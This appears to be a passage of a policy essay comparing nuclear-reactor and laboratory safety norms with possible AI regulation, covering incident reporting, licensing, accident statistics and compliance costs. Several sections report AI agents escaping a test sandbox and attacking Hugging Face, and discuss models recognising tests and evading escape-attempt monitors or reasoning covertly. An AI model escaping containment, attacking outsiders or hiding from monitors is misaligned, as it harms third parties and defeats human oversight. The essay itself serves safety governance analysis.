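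Vaccine makers learned after more serious harm. In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on the day scientists announced the results of a huge trial. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. Those batches paralysed about 200 people, including relatives and neighbours of vaccinated children, and killed ten. During the trial, the manufacturers, the government and Salk's laboratory had all tested batches, but after licensing the government relied mostly on the manufacturers' own tests. The government suspended vaccination, tightened testing and resumed vaccination within weeks.

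Gradual release is therefore compatible with strict regulation. A modern vaccine is tested on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on thousands. A new reactor's operators raise its power in steps and run tests at each one. In both cases the company learns by trying things, but it keeps early errors small and does not decide alone when to go further. Premise 2 is easier to defend if it requires only these two precautions in work where a failure could be grave, and this weaker version still supports most of the norms.

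OpenAI's practice in 2026 didn't meet even the weaker version. Its defence of gradual release concerns products that people choose to use, but its agents attacked outsiders during training and tests. The company also didn't learn quickly from its errors. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *AI in the AM* (2026) that there had been "precisely zero cases" in which the researchers running the tests noticed the problem before anyone else. He added that companies could build real-time alerts from the existing logs, even if false alarms were too common for the system to block actions automatically.

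Other companies also need to know what went wrong. Eight days after Hugging Face announced the attack, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calling on OpenAI to share far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". OpenAI later published more. Even so, anyone who defends trial and error has good reason to support mandatory reporting, because it lets other companies learn from each error.

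### Different uses of the nuclear analogy

Most critics of nuclear comparisons attack something like premise 3, the claim that AI is similar enough for the norms to work. For a review of the analogy, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies and policy papers, using terms such as "nuclear governance" and "arms control" together with "artificial intelligence", and followed up the reference lists of the works selected. The review includes only works that draw explicitly on the nuclear domain to discuss AI risk or governance. It excludes works that engage too little with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendation for AI.

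The central finding is that the analogy is useful even if the two technologies aren't alike. Scholars can use it to describe competition between states and to learn what to avoid, as with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The analogy also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once discussed similar ones.

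These uses are a reply to critics who call the analogy worthless, but they do little to support premise 3. A proposal to require licences and inspectors for AI companies would copy a nuclear institution, and the similarities between AI and nuclear power do matter in that case.

Hatz's other finding supports premise 3 more directly. Most works on an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the model, such as the difficulty of monitoring software and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. The works on domestic safety regulation are "quite optimistic" that governments can build on proven frameworks and adapt them to AI. This contrast is believable, because a state can inspect a company on its own territory without negotiating with a rival power. But the selection rules probably make the literature look more hopeful than it is, since an author who concluded that nuclear safety offers AI nothing might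 well have made no recommendation and so been left out. The domestic group is also small and recent, and its works mostly propose rules without testing them.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argued in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. Nuclear inspectors can distinguish a peaceful programme from a military one because a power station has no need for bomb-grade uranium. There is no such test for AI, because a system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Missiles and centrifuges are also hard to move unnoticed, whereas anyone can download an openly released model. These are objections to a non-proliferation treaty and have little bearing on whether OpenAI should report a failed sandbox within hours.

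Klyman and Piliero, two of the analogy's leading critics, reject the comparison with bombs but accept much of the comparison with laboratories, and they recommend several of the norms. They want governments to consider requiring developers of advanced commercial systems to assess the risks in secure facilities before deployment. They suggest that scientists building an AI capable of a massive cyberattack could face standards like those for gain-of-function research on lethal pathogens. They would also consider grading laboratories by the concern they raise, and separating the agency that authorises laboratories from the one that shuts them down.

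*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) is also mainly about weapons. Among other things, Gibbons criticises the use of the atomic bomb project as a model for AI. In 2024, for example, a US congressional commission recommended a similar programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Used this way, the nuclear analogy supports more speed and secrecy, nearly the opposite of what Robinson took from power stations. Gibbons finds the weapons comparison helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much depends on single people. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. A licence would address this concern directly, because the head of the company could no longer make that decision alone.

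Gibbons also points out that the harm from AI comes after a model is released, when people use it maliciously. This criticism does apply to civil safety. A nuclear plant sells electricity and a laboratory publishes findings, but both keep the hazardous material on site. An AI company that releases a model gives its customers access to the hazard itself. Reactor and laboratory norms are therefore a better guide to training and testing than to release, for which the regulation of medicines may be a closer parallel.

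In the October podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, governing the technology at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Their argument supports focusing on domestic safety rules, but their doubts about the weapons analogy do not by themselves show that such rules would work.

### Copies, uses and speed

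Copying weakens containment and the power to withdraw a licence more than it weakens the other norms. When the NRC closes a reactor, the hazard stays on the site, but an order against an AI company does not affect copies that others already hold. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that many observers estimate openly available models are only three to six months behind the closed ones that attacked Hugging Face, and that users can sometimes remove the open models' guardrails.

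Biologists have dealt with a milder form of the problem for decades, because anyone with a vial of bacteria can grow more. The select agent rules therefore control who gets the first vial. The equivalent for AI is strong security around the model weights, and until the weights leave the company, licensing, inspection and reporting can work much as they do elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan object that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, since the main techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. Klyman and Piliero reply, in effect, that training still takes scarce chips. Both points can be true, because the chip shortage does more to limit who can build the first model with a given ability than who can build the tenth.

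Engineers can list the main things that might go wrong when a reactor makes electricity, but nobody can write a safety case for everything that customers might do with a general-purpose AI model. Regulators of medicine or aviation could examine the uses in their own industries, as they already do with other software. A safety case is much easier to write before release. In a test of hacking ability, for example, the developer chooses the task, the tools and the network connections, so it can reasonably be expected to argue that that setup is safe.

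Fast change in AI mainly weakens licensing that takes a long time. If a regulator took a year to decide on an AI model, about as long as the NRC now allows for most contested hearings, openly available models would probably catch up before the decision, so the delay would do little to prevent misuse. It could still prevent an accident in the company's own tests, which involve its newest and most capable models. Written technical standards also go out of date quickly. Other norms hardly depend on the design of the hazard. An inspector with an office in the building can keep up with new models as they arrive, and a worker can ask what might go wrong with any of them.

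### Failures that nobody understands

Developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did. This makes a safety case harder to write and weakens probabilistic risk assessment, which already suffers from the lack of failure statistics. It also gives companies an excuse for failures. Lawfare observes that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. But the agents got out through a software service with its own internet connection, a weakness that an ordinary safety engineer would recognise. Nuclear experience may therefore still be useful, even when a model's behaviour is poorly understood.

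Engineers can also plan for a failure without fully understanding it. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at the university, said that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless somebody explicitly trains them otherwise. This explanation is rough, but it is enough to justify a second barrier, just as a reactor designer can add a backup valve without knowing why the first one will stick. Defence in depth therefore still applies despite this difference, and so does reporting, provided somebody is watching closely enough to notice a failure.

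### Private companies

Klyman and Piliero note that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. This differs from the early nuclear age and complicates a treaty between governments that do not own the technology. It is a much weaker objection to domestic safety rules, because private companies own most American power reactors and the NRC's licences were designed for them.

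Private ownership weakens norms that depend on grant conditions or goodwill, because a developer with private investors may not need a grant. Cappos said that competition gives AI companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally, and called this "the fundamental dilemma". His argument supports binding rules over voluntary ones, because a rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

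### A hazard with a strategy

Unlike a valve or a virus, an AI agent may plan ahead. This weakens every norm that treats a model's behaviour in tests as evidence, including capability thresholds and much of a safety case, because models can often recognise a test. Near-miss counts also become less reliable, since a fall in blocked escape attempts could mean that the agents have stopped trying or that they have found a way that the monitor does not detect. Norms that do not rely on the model's cooperation remain more reliable, such as leaving out the network cable, inspecting who can change the sandbox, or requiring more than one person to approve a test.

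Part of premise 3 that is true today could become false as models improve. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers largely expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If they are right, monitors that read a model's written reasoning would catch less. A licence would then need to expire or require a fresh review when such a monitor stopped working, even if the company had changed nothing else.

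## Whether the norms made nuclear and laboratory work safer, and what they cost

Decades of records bear on the last two premises, that the norms made nuclear and laboratory work safer and that applying them to AI would be worth the cost. The records are much better for nuclear power than for laboratories, but even the nuclear records show more clearly that safety improved than why it did.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

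If coal supplied all the electricity for a European town of 150,000 people, about 25 of them would die early every year, mostly from air pollution, according to Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* Gas would kill about three a year, and nuclear power one person every 33 years. Such a town uses about one terawatt-hour (TWh) a year. The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, spread over all the nuclear electricity the world generated from 1965 to 2021:

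(433 + 2,314) ÷ 96,876 TWh ≈ 0.03 deaths per TWh

Chernobyl's death toll is disputed because nobody can tell which later cancers the radiation caused. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. With that number, nuclear power's death rate rises to 0.19 per TWh, and coal's is still about 130 times higher. Nearly all of the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation, which was a safety measure, and not from radiation. Many of the dead were old or already ill.

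This comparison shows that nuclear power is much safer than coal, but it doesn't show that the norms are the reason. Coal plants kill people even when they run normally, whereas a carelessly run reactor may harm nobody until it has an accident. A better test is whether reactors became safer as the norms grew stronger.

### The American record since the 1980s

The norms made nuclear power safer, at least in the United States. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the average American plant had almost 2.5 "significant events" in 1985 and 0.1 in 2007. Significant events have serious safety implications, such as degraded safety equipment or a shutdown with complications. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007, and workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80 per cent.

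The gains have lasted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that significant events have stayed at almost zero for more than 25 years. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial count, lists 464 automatic shutdowns since 2011, or about 30 a year. Single years are less informative than the longer trend. The commission's data in *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* show that automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from 0.64 in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008. The 2003 figure was 0.75, partly because a blackout that August shut down nine American reactors.

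The NRC credits safety improvements to its own reforms, including resident inspectors, immediate reporting of serious events and more attention to human error. It has an interest in that explanation, and it also decides which events count as significant. Davis-Besse's reactor lid was corroding during years when the safety indicators looked excellent. The main difficulty is the lack of a comparison group, because every plant got NRC inspectors, visits from INPO, better equipment and more experienced operators over the same years.

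Some changes can still be traced more to one cause than another. Regulation is probably the main reason owners took precautions that earn them nothing, such as making evacuation plans and separating backup cables after the Browns Ferry fire. It explains less of the fall in shutdowns, since no law limited how often a plant could shut down. Peer pressure is a better explanation, because INPO counted each member's shutdowns and set goals for the industry. So is profit, because a reactor that shuts down sells no electricity. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1985 and about 92 per cent in 2007.

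In 2007 the average worker with a measurable radiation dose received about 0.1 rem, a fiftieth of the legal limit, so the limit itself did not force doses down. But the NRC also requires plants to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and INPO compared plants on their doses.

### Plants before and after a sale

The economist Catherine Hausman found a comparison group for one of these causes. From the late 1990s, as states opened electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to cut costs. Others expected them to work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns (Hausman, 2011, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*).

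Hausman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at plants that were sold with the change at plants that were not. Suppose incidents fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold plants and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The estimated effect of the sale would be only the extra drop of 0.2, because the other plants show what would probably have happened without it.

The published study, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), found that safety improved after the sales. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), a summary for general readers, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Either result counts against the belief that a profit motive makes a nuclear plant more dangerous.

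A large reactor produces about 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth nearly $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. According to NukeWorker, reactors take an average of about 11 days to return to full power after a shutdown, so one incident might cost an owner up to $10 million. A utility with regulated prices could often pass such a loss on to its customers, but an independent company could not.

But the study does not show that profit can replace regulation. Both sold and unsold plants kept their NRC inspectors and INPO visits, so Hausman compared two kinds of owner under the same safety norms. Profit also gives owners more reason to prevent the fairly common incidents that stop production than to prevent a meltdown, which they may never see and could not fully pay for. In AI, even the incentive to prevent the more common incidents is weak, since the attack on Hugging Face did not interrupt OpenAI's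 sales.

### Infections and escapes from laboratories

Laboratories have no record comparable to the one for American reactors. The closest is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, *The Lancet Microbe*, 2023), a search of published reports that found 309 people infected at work with 51 pathogens, eight of whom died. Three died of meningococcal disease, two of plague, and one each of salmonella, Ebola and the human form of mad cow disease.

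Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 per cent of the infections. Only three infections involved agents from the most dangerous risk group, while 81 per cent involved risk group 2, which includes salmonella. This may mean that strict containment works, but it may also reflect how few people work with Ebola and how many students work with salmonella, sometimes carelessly. One salmonella outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 of the 309 cases.

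The review also lists 16 escapes, including the CDC's anthrax and bird flu mistakes, the shipments from Dugway and the leak at Pirbright. Four stayed inside the laboratory's outer barrier, and most of the others infected few people or none. The main exception was a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, where workers used expired disinfectant in 2019 and *Brucella* bacteria got out. The leak infected 10,528 people, about 34 times as many as all the workplace infections in the review, and the usual accidents would have given no warning of it.

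Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States. American laboratories are unlikely to be that much more dangerous than those elsewhere, so the difference is mostly due to how countries report and publish accidents. The search covered only English, Chinese and German, and it left out exposures that caused no infection. A worwho catches tuberculosis may also never learn whether the infection came from a laboratory culture or from a person outside work. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their count may be only a small part of the total.

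A later review suggests that they were right. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) found 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. If the earlier count had been complete, about 400 of these would have occurred in the three extra years, or more than 130 a year, after two decades with about 14 a year. The second search almost certainly found infections from the earlier period that the first had missed.

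Even a complete count of infections would not show whether laboratories had become safer, because nobody knows how much work they do:

infection rate = infections ÷ hours of laboratory work

If a country's reported infections fall from 20 a year to 10 over a decade, the infection rate per hour of work may have fallen by three-quarters or not changed. It fell by three-quarters if the hours doubled and laboratories reported the same share of their infections, but it did not change if the hours stayed the same and the share of infections that laboratories reported halved. Canada's figure of about six exposure incidents per 100 licences is the closest to a usable rate, but one licence may cover a single room or a whole university.

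Reviewers since the 1940s have usually lacked this denominator. In 1951 two American researchers, Sulkin and Pike, surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, a death rate of 2.9 per cent among the infected. The rate in the 2023 review is 2.6 per cent. The similar rates could mean that laboratories made no progress in half a century, or they could equally mean that journals have always preferred to publish serious cases.

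The evidence is better for some individual precautions. In an early study of 50 typhoid infections in laboratories, investigators could trace the route of 23, and 16 of those came from sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth. Banning this practice and providing cheap mechanical pipettes removes that route, whatever the total number of infections.

The evidence on wider rules is thin. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that regulation has increased in recent decades, that accidents still happen regularly and that few countries require laboratories to report them. *Catching bugs*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, judges that the American select agent programme has done good, partly because it has suspended or revoked the registration of at least ten organisations. Those actions show that inspectors found laboratories they considered unsafe, but not how many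 accidents this prevented.

AI may soon make the missing denominator for accident rates matter more. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that AI will increase the speed and volume of biological work and bring in hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and others with little safety training. If the volume doubled while the accident rate fell by a quarter, there would still be 50 per cent more accidents. GovAI proposes a biosafety certificate for access to the AI models with the riskiest biological abilities, a central registry of accidents and near misses, and containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review. The registry seems the best first step, since without it nobody will be able to tell whether the other measures work.

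### What safety rules added to the price of a reactor

Safety rules alone cannot explain why reactors became much more expensive in the United States as those rules multiplied, though critics of regulation often blame them. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors built worldwide. All seven countries had safety rules, but costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea.

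The study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant could be built in one night. Jonathan Koomey and other energy researchers objected that such choices hid the real cost of building reactors. Delay raises costs mainly through interest. An owner who has borrowed $5 billion at 8 per cent pays $400 million for each extra year before the plant opens. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell 1992) describes how licensing slowed after the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island, while owners had to refit existing plants. A strict rule that stays the same may therefore cost less than a milder one that changes during construction.

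*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down American construction costs item by item. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Hourly labour productivity at recent projects was as low as one thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Safety rules may also account for some of the soft costs, because the work has to be documented and inspected, so the costs of regulation are hard to separate from those of poor management.

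Some safety spending may even have been counterproductive. Nichols and Wildavsky, two critics of the NRC, argued in a 1987 article, *Nuclear Power Regulation*, that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new dangers. At Fukushima Daiichi, for example, designers missed an interaction that let hydrogen flow from Unit 3 to Unit 4 through the exhaust system. This is a reason to test additions carefully, though the fall in significant events suggests that the changes of the 1980s did not make American plants more dangerous overall.

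### Coal burned instead

The largest cost of nuclear safety rules may have fallen on people who breathed coal smoke. A large reactor produces about 7.9 TWh a year. If a rule delays it for a year and coal plants fill the gap, Our World in Data's rate gives:

7.9 TWh × 25 deaths per TWh ≈ 200 deaths

The rule would have to prevent a great deal of harm to justify that. Suppose a plant would have a large release once in 100,000 years, killing 10,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, or six over a 60-year life, so even a rule that removed the entire risk would save far fewer people than the year's delay killed. If gas filled the gap, the delay would cause about 24 deaths, still more than the rule could prevent. If wind or solar power filled it, the delay would kill almost nobody. The calculation also assumes a plant that is already very safe, and plants are that safe partly because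 of earlier rules. It is therefore an argument only against adding more rules to such a plant.

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority closed its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants over safety problems, when the NRC had tightened its scrutiny. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants replaced nearly all the lost electricity and that average birth weight fell where coal pollution rose most. A political decision, rather than a safety rule, led Germany to close its reactors after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the resulting increase in pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

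### The loosening of nuclear regulation

Reformers in the United States and Britain now argue that regulators have considered the dangers of building reactors but ignored those of not building them. President Trump made this case against the NRC in his order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. The faster hearings and the narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards follow from the order.

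Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are weak evidence for the order. The NRC took about four years to license them, and the builders then took more than ten to finish them. An 18-month limit on licensing would have helped, but most of the delay came during construction.

The order also told the NRC to reconsider how it treats small doses of radiation. Under the linear no-threshold model, harm is proportional to dose, however small. If 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points, then 1 millisievert raises it by 1 in 20,000. Reformers think the model exaggerates the harm of tiny doses and leads plants to spend heavily on preventing almost no harm. Studies can hardly settle the matter, because cancer is so common that they can't reliably detect such a small increase. The NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model in 2021, so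 if it abandons it now, it should be able to explain what new evidence persuaded it.

Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations in November 2025. It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and proposed a single commission to take the lead among the country's overlapping regulators. It also wanted clearer limits on when a risk is low enough that an operator need not reduce it further. One of its best-known examples was a set of measures to protect fish at the Hinkley Point C power station, which cost about £700 million and included a sound system that would have saved less than one salmon a year. This was wasteful, but such rules don't concern reactor safety, so simplifying them would not make a meltdown more likely.

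Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, instead attribute the loosening to AI companies' demand for power. They cite a forecast that data centres' demand for power will grow by 160 per cent by 2030, and they put the extra nuclear power that AI companies want by 2028 at between 5 and 50 gigawatts. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so weaker rules could not deliver that power in time. They also object to AI companies investing in the nuclear firms that will supply them, because this could pressure those firms to hurry.

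The point about timing is convincing, but the claim about motive is only partly so. Congress had already passed a law to speed up nuclear licensing in 2024, with large majorities from both parties, and complaints about the NRC began long before chatbots existed. AI demand explains the urgency better than it explains the reforms. Still, AI companies may now be helping to weaken the norms that Robinson wanted them to copy.

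### What the norms might cost in AI

Complying with a safety rule takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. Kahn similarly argues in *Simplifying the Regulation of Small Nuclear Reactors* that nuclear rules protect established companies from makers of small reactors. Hostile critics suspect that AI companies want this result. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a post on a personal blog, accuses Amodei of trying to regulate openly available models and win the leading companies an exemption from competition law.

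Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. A rule may be good even if a company wants it for selfish reasons. A better test than motive is whether a small competitor could comply at a reasonable cost, and a rule that required every developer to keep a staff of evaluators would fail it.

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he cites his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later as a personal reason for urgency. Suppose AI would eventually save a million lives a year. A six-week delay would then mean about 115,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 70,000. Someone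 who takes Hubinger's estimate seriously will think a delay could easily do that, while someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will count only the 115,000 deaths. The disagreement resembles the one over coal, except that epidemiologists have measured coal's harm, whereas the lives AI would save and the reduction in extinction risk are both guesses.

Developers could also move, since a company can train a model in any country that has the chips and the electricity, whereas a nuclear plant cannot leave the country that regulates it. Large developers would find it hard to escape rules tied to sales, such as those the EU applies to any general-purpose model offered there, but they could more easily avoid rules on internal tests.

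Even developers who did not relocate might lose ground to foreign ones. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and a regulator imposes four hold points of two weeks each on every model. A company that trains two models a year would spend 16 weeks a year waiting. If it could do no other work during those weeks, it would use up its lead in about two and a half years. In practice, much of the work could continue during a review, though openly available models would keep improving in that time.

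### One company slowing alone

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision; the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from its core development teams to safety-related work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

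The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks, but thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the delay stops one training run while research and development continue. Anthropic had earlier said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, as Downes (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

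The estimate is a good argument against relying on individual companies to slow the whole field, but it measures only when dangerous abilities arrive, not whether a thief could steal Anthropic's next model in February. Shutting down one nuclear plant to repair a valve protects the people who live near it, even though it makes no other plant safer. Similarly, a company that better secures its model weights reduces the risk of their theft, whatever its rivals do.

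Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also expects good practices to spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. Unlike INPO's peer pressure, this has no inspectors or insurer behind it. It may well work for practices that recruits can see, but few of them would know whether a sandbox had an open connection. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program also shows that a visible promise can mean little.

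### Rules for everyone, scaled to the hazard

Amodei proposes a law to slow every developer together, under which they could not use a new and much more capable model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is meanwhile trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that the voluntary wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay it by about two months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a longer wait of perhaps nine months, along with a government able to measure models' abilities for itself.

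They disagree more sharply over what to do about China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Both therefore accept that American rules alone can gain only as much time as the American lead provides.

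Most of the norms need much less time than that, especially if the rules are scaled to the hazard, as biosafety levels are. A start-up that builds a customer-service program on someone else's model would need no licence, while testing a frontier model's hacking ability would first require an outside check of the sandbox. California's SB 53 scales its main duties partly by revenue, which spares small companies, including any with a dangerous model. Biosafety levels avoid this mistake, since even a small laboratory needs BSL-4 to grow Ebola virus.

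That still leaves the small company with a large bill. Governments could reduce it by paying for shared test environments, which a start-up would rent for a few weeks, as small biotechnology firms rent high-containment laboratories instead of building their own. A two-day check would hardly affect any company's competitive position. Reporting a failed sandbox would take a few hours of staff time and need not delay a launch.
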